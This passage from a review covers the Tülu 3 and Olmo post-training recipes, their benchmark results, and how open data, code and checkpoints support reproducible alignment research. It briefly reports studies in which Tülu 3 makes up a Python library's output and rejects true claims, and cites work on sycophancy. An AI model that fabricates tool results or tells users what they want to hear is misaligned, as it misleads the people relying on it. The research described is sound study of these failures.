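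At 70B, Tülu 3 averaged 76.2, above Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3), Llama (74.1), Qwen 2.5 72B (72.8) and GPT-4o mini (69.6). Its lead over Qwen comes almost entirely from DROP, a reading test on which Qwen scored 34.2. The team says that many such low scores reflect formatting failures. Without DROP, Tülu averages 76.4 and Qwen 76.3. The comparison with the two closed models, Claude and GPT-4o mini, is also uncertain because the team had to estimate some of those models' scores statistically.

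The held-out tests are a better check, because the team didn't look at their results while developing the recipe. On seven of these tests, Tülu 3 averaged 34.2 at 8B and 47.2 at 70B. Llama's instruct models averaged 36.4 and 51.3, and were ahead on six of the seven tests at both sizes. Lambert and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 "generalizes well". It did beat Hermes 3, another set of assistants built on the same base models, but it lost the lead it had held over Llama's instruct models on the development tests. This comparison is limited, because the held-out set had no safety test, where Tülu 3 was strong, and nobody outside Meta can check whether Llama was trained on some of the questions.

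For the 8B model, the average score on held-out tests rose with each training stage, from 29.9 after instruction tuning to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. Coding was an exception, with the score on a difficult programming test falling from 11.5 to 7.4.

Instruction following generalized worst to unseen tests. The 8B model scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 24.3 on a new set of 52 kinds of constraint that the team wrote. Llama and Hermes had similar drops. The persona data had added 19 points on IFEval, but on the new constraints the instruction-tuned model scored 17.6 with that data and 18.0 without it. The model had apparently learned little beyond IFEval's own constraints. The maths data did transfer, since removing it cut the score on an unseen maths test from 32.3 to 23.3.

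### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Walsh and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2, keeping all three training stages. They favoured data with permissive licences, prepared separate preference data for each model size, and ran RLVR in several rounds instead of one.

They also trained the models on more maths before post-training began. The last part of OLMo 2's pre-training, called mid-training, drew on a maths collection of 10.7 billion tokens, most of them synthetic, which included GSM8K's training questions. OLMo 2's results therefore don't isolate the effect of the Tülu recipe. Walsh and colleagues described the finished models as competitive with GPT-4o mini. Ai2 (2025) called the 32B version the first fully open model to outperform GPT-4o mini.

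Olmo 3, from November 2025, has three post-trained versions. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips instruction tuning and DPO so that researchers can study reinforcement learning on a base model. Think and Instruct still go through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR, but Ettinger and colleagues built new datasets for each stage. Think's instruction data contains long worked reasoning. Its preference pairs follow Delta Learning, which relies more on the difference in quality between two responses than on the quality of the better one. For Instruct, the team added multi-turn conversations and adjusted the preference data to encourage short answers.

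Reinforcement learning changed the most. Ettinger and colleagues extended it from maths and instruction following to code and general chat, where a program can't always check the answer. In December 2025 they released Olmo 3.1 Think, after continuing the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days. They report that this added more than 5 points on AIME, a maths competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a newer test with constraints that aren't in IFEval. The same stage had barely changed Tülu 3's average score.

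The table compares the result with two fully open models, OLMo 2 and LLM360's K2-V2, and with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.2 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
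| MMLU | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| PopQA (lesser-known facts) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 32.2 | 30.7 |

Olmo 3 Think is far better than OLMo 2 at maths and coding, partly because of better post-training, but also because it has a stronger base model and produces much more text before it answers. However, it recalls fewer obscure facts than OLMo 2 did. It beats Qwen 3 32B on seven of the 16 tests in the full comparison and trails on the other nine. Its average is slightly higher (75.9 against 75.1), but only because of IFBench. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

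### Where fully open models stand in late 2026

AI2's releases in 2026 include several small models for research. In March, AI2 introduced Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that combines the usual attention layers with recurrent ones, which need less memory for long texts. Olmicro followed on 30 November, with five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a way to study, without much computing power, how language models learn.

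Post-training methods from Olmo 3 carry over to models this small. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese summary, says that reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest base model raised its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, from 37.4% to 77.3%. The model still fell short of some other base models whose training focused on maths and code.

The Tülu name now also covers research agents. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December, describes a fully open 4B model that learned to search for information entirely in simulated environments. Other fully open projects order the training stages differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

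AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news page, cites a Hugging Face report from autumn 2026 that puts open-weight models two to five months behind the best closed ones, at about a tenth of the cost. Fully open models are probably further behind. In December 2025, the strongest fully open 32B model was roughly level with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model released the previous spring, and the small models AI2 has released since then don't close that gap. In October 2026, AI2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This could help AI2 build larger fully open models.

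## Does reproducible alignment research need open data, code and recipes?

Tülu and OLMo trail the best closed models, so much of the case for them depends on what outsiders can do with the data, code and recipes. Outsiders need all three to repeat a post-training result closely, and they usually need the data to trace a behaviour to its cause. But researchers can do a good deal of alignment work with only the weights, and some by only prompting a model.

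### The case for openness

In his research statement, Wang notes that people often call data the "secret sauce" of leading models, and he describes current data practices as "unscientific". He argues that most of these models are built by for-profit companies with little incentive to open them to scientific study, so researchers, policymakers and the public struggle to judge whether a model works, is safe, protects privacy and complies with the law. Wang's dissertation presents open data ecosystems as part of the solution. Lambert and colleagues consider data and recipes both the most important part of post-training and "the portion with the least transparency".

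If data shapes behaviour and only the developer can see the data, nobody else can say with confidence why a model behaves as it does. This argument conflates the separate claims that outsiders need openness to reproduce a result, to explain it, and to hold the developer to account. A lab may reproduce a score without understanding it, and a regulator can penalise a company for a harmful product without retraining the model.

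### Repeating a result

A test score means little if the model trained on the test questions. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues looked for 8-grams, or runs of eight tokens, that appear in both a training prompt and a test question. They counted the two as overlapping if the shared 8-grams covered more than half of the question's tokens.

Suppose a 30-token question shares an unbroken run of 18 tokens with a training prompt. All 18 count as matches, which is 60% of the question, so the rule flags it. If the same 18 tokens were split into three separate runs of six, the texts would share no 8-gram and the rule would find no matches.

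The team treated a dataset as contaminated when it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They dropped every dataset that overlapped this much with a held-out test. If the overlap was with a development test, they dropped the dataset when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted only the matching prompts. NuminaMath-TIR, a public collection of maths problems, lost 11.3% of its prompts (about 8,000) because they overlapped with the MATH test. WildChat lost 5.4% of its prompts, and Evol CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset, lost 3.5%.

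The rule catches copied problems where only the numbers have changed, but it can miss paraphrases. The team also tried comparing meanings, but couldn't reliably tell a paraphrase from a different problem on the same topic. Anyone who thinks the rule is too lax can download the data and apply a stricter one.

Data alone would not have been enough to repeat the results, because common training software averaged the loss incorrectly. Early in the project, the team noticed that models trained with its own code performed differently from models trained in other setups. It traced most of the gap to the Transformers software library. A GPU often can't hold a whole batch of examples, so the software processes the batch in pieces. Transformers averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave each piece equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained.

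If one example has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens and a total loss of 90, processing them together gives an average loss of 110/100, or 1.1 per token. Processing them separately gives averages of 2 and 1, whose mean is 1.5. This gives each token in the short example nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Two groups with the same data and the same settings on paper could therefore train different models just because they split their batches differently. The team fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them and adjusting the learning rate to match. A written recipe would hardly have helped, since the people writing it could only have mentioned the error if they knew about it.

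Even with the same data and code, a rerun can give a different score. Lambert and colleagues repeated instruction tuning with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. At 8B, five seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1. At 70B, three seeds gave 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. Someone who ran the 70B recipe once could get a score 2.6 points below the published one without making a mistake. That gap is larger than the finished 70B model's 2.1-point lead over Meta's on the development tests.

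Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation. To save time, the team's software generates new responses while the model is still training on old ones, so the training data can lag by an unpredictable amount. To make runs easier to repeat, the team kept the lag constant by always training on the second most recent batch. Open releases make it possible to repeat a run, but its result has to be compared with a range of scores rather than a single one, and three seeds give only a rough idea of how wide that range is.

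### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Open post-training data has helped most clearly in explaining model behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, built a search tool that writes prompts, scores the replies and recombines the features of prompts that caused failures. The tool doesn't need a model's weights, and it found failures in closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For instance, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

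The team could see the closed models' failures but not the training examples behind them. With Tülu 3, it could also examine the training data. The team had a language model describe features of every prompt and response in the instruction data. Given a bad reply, a second tool finds the 1,000 most similar response features and counts which prompt features tend to accompany them. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

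The team also retrained the model to test the cause of one of its errors. About 250 training examples teach the model to reject false claims about inventions, as in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the team removed such examples, or added others that confirmed true claims, the model made this mistake less often. It still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

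Another pattern affected test scores. In NuminaMath, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra that Tülu 3 can't run. NuminaMath's prompts also contain far more LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, than those in the other maths datasets. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, made up the library's output and got more answers wrong. It did this even after RLVR on maths. This is good evidence that the data caused these failures, though the team traced them only to the instruction data and didn't rerun the later stages in its retraining experiments.

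Other researchers have used smaller parts of the release. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares Tülu 3's checkpoints after each stage, along with a version trained without safety data, to study how alignment training affects models' faithfulness to their task. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines individual Tülu 3 data sources to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

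Outsiders can search OLMo's training data back to pre-training. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI2 tool that looks for word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data, which for OLMo 2 32B is 4.6 trillion tokens. A pre-sorted index lets it finish in about 4.5 seconds. The tool keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance and retrieves up to ten passages for each. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and a step of its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data.

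A match is weaker evidence than retraining, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the matched text caused the output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to OLMo 2 32B's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The matches therefore explain little about why the model decided as it did. The tool also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it did poorly on code snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

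### The puzzle of random rewards

A dispute about RLVR shows how far researchers can get with weights alone. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained several models on maths problems and varied the reward. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Rewarding correct answers raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model, by 29.1 points on MATH-500. Rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers by 24.1. OLMo 2 7B made significant gains only when the reward was for correct answers. (The team overlaps with AI2's. Lambert and Hajishirzi are both authors.)

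The practical lesson was that a method tested only on Qwen may work because of something specific to Qwen. Researchers could learn this without open training data because anyone can download Qwen's weights. Shao and colleagues also found part of a mechanism by reading the model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its reasoning as Python code, and it was correct 60.9% of the time when it did so, compared with 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The researchers later attributed this increase to a feature of GRPO that can amplify whatever a model already tends to do.

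But researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, again found that random rewards helped Qwen and not Llama, and attributed the difference to memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. That makes contamination very likely. Searching the training data would show directly whether the problems were there, but outsiders can't search Qwen's.

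The checkpoints AI2 published from OLMo 2 7B's training allowed a different kind of test. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning from many of them in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a study led from the University of Toronto. Their main test was newly generated school arithmetic.

After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards improved the model by more than about half a point. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain.

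The problems were new, so memorised answers can't fully explain these gains. The quality of the rewarded responses can't fully explain them either, because the team trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the mid-training checkpoint gained more (13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of responses, 4.5 against 0.6 with the other).

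However, the effect was erratic. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This inconsistency may be why the finished OLMo 2 had seemed unaffected by random rewards.

Mao and colleagues think the model's readiness to learn had changed. OLMo's published data suggests a more specific possible explanation, which their experiments don't test. OLMo 2 was first trained on its large maths collection, including GSM8K's training questions, during mid-training, and the test problems were in GSM8K's style. A researcher could check this explanation by repeating mid-training without that collection, but nobody outside Alibaba could run the equivalent experiment on Qwen.

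### Licences and accountability

Openness also lets outsiders check whether a developer had the right to use its data. ShareGPT had been one of the best datasets in the first Tülu study, but its users had shared their conversations without agreeing to their use in training. Lambert and colleagues therefore left it out of Tülu 3 and used WildChat instead. They also removed part of UltraFeedback and decided against HelpSteer2 because both had taken prompts from ShareGPT.

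Wang writes that he tracked the data's sources and licences by hand, a slow process that "is not scalable" to a large number of sources. Tracking also begins to fail once people have filtered, merged and rewritten a dataset several times. He wants better tools for recording where data came from and for attributing a model's output to its training data, so that people whose work went into a model can get credit. He expects this work to need lawyers and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

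Publishing the data also lets outsiders test AI2's technical choices without asking permission. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) started from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on Tülu 3's instruction data and compared Tülu 3's preference data with a newly curated mix of about 190,000 pairs. The new mix scored higher on two standard sets of tests, by 68.5 to 66.3 and 42.8 to 40.7, although it was about 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 8B mix. AI2 had picked its mix using its own tests, so this doesn't show that it chose badly.

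Accountability requires disclosure, someone to examine what is disclosed, and someone else with the power to make the developer act. When a dataset is published, people the developer did not choose can examine it.

### Closed models inside an open recipe

Nobody outside Meta can rerun Tülu 3 from the beginning, because Llama's pre-training data is closed. Closed models also produced much of Tülu's own data. Besides rating the preference data, GPT-4o wrote the persona-based maths problems and their solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions. The saved outputs are public, so others can repeat the training, but repeating the data generation depends on companies keeping old models available. When Lambert and colleagues updated the UltraFeedback pipeline, they had to replace models, such as WizardLM, that they could no longer get.

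OLMo removes the dependence on Llama. The dependence on closed models as judges also looks avoidable. In a test on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, a model trained with ratings from Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2, compared with 57.3 for one trained with GPT-4o's ratings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the source of the method behind Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, estimates that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. It also reports that preference tuning can work without any model stronger than the one being trained.

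Neither finding covers the instruction data, where GPT-4o wrote many of the responses Tülu was trained on. Researchers can trace a behavior in Tülu to those responses, but they can't trace it back to GPT-4o's own training.

### The cost of running it again

Few groups can afford to repeat everything. The table gives the GPU-hours for the final Tülu 3 runs, calculated from the training times and GPU counts that Lambert and colleagues report.

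| Stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 192 | 3,200 |
| DPO | 80 | 1,216 |
| RLVR | 520 | 2,880 |

The 8B reward model took another 72 GPU-hours, and RLVR on the 405B model took 11,776. These figures leave out the many trial runs behind the final recipe. The team preferred DPO to PPO for learning from preferences because, in its comparison, PPO used about 14 times as many GPU-hours and scored slightly lower.

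A university group could run the 8B recipe, which takes under 900 GPU-hours in total. But pre-training Olmo 3's 32B base model took 47 days and nearly 1.2 million GPU-hours, so almost nobody will check that result by repeating it.

Outside researchers have rarely needed to rerun the full pipeline. Murray's team retrained on altered instruction data, and Mao's ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning from checkpoints AI2 had already trained. The intermediate checkpoints may save more money than any other part of the release, since they let a small group start partway through an expensive training process.

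### Weights, assessors and misuse

Much alignment research doesn't need open data, code or recipes. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, finetune it or test its defences with the weights alone, and they first found the random-reward effect in an open-weight model. Closed laboratories also publish findings about their own systems. Anthropic, for example, contributed to the work on chunky post-training. Some closed laboratories now give outside assessors access too.

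Assessors may be better placed than the public to hold a company to account, because they can examine powerful systems that it would never release. But they work on terms the company has agreed to, and other scientists can't check their analysis against the same evidence. When a laboratory uses private data to explain a behaviour, readers have to take its word. Open data therefore matters much more for claims about what causes a behaviour than for showing that the behaviour exists.

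Open releases may also help people who want to misuse a model, since a recipe that includes safety training shows them which steps to leave out. For Tülu 3, the extra risk from publishing data and code is probably small, because anyone with the weights can already finetune them and stronger open-weight models are available. This argument gets weaker as open models approach the most capable closed ones, and it is weaker still for data that teaches a dangerous skill. In those cases, a developer could withhold the risky part and publish the rest, though this would make the work harder to reproduce.
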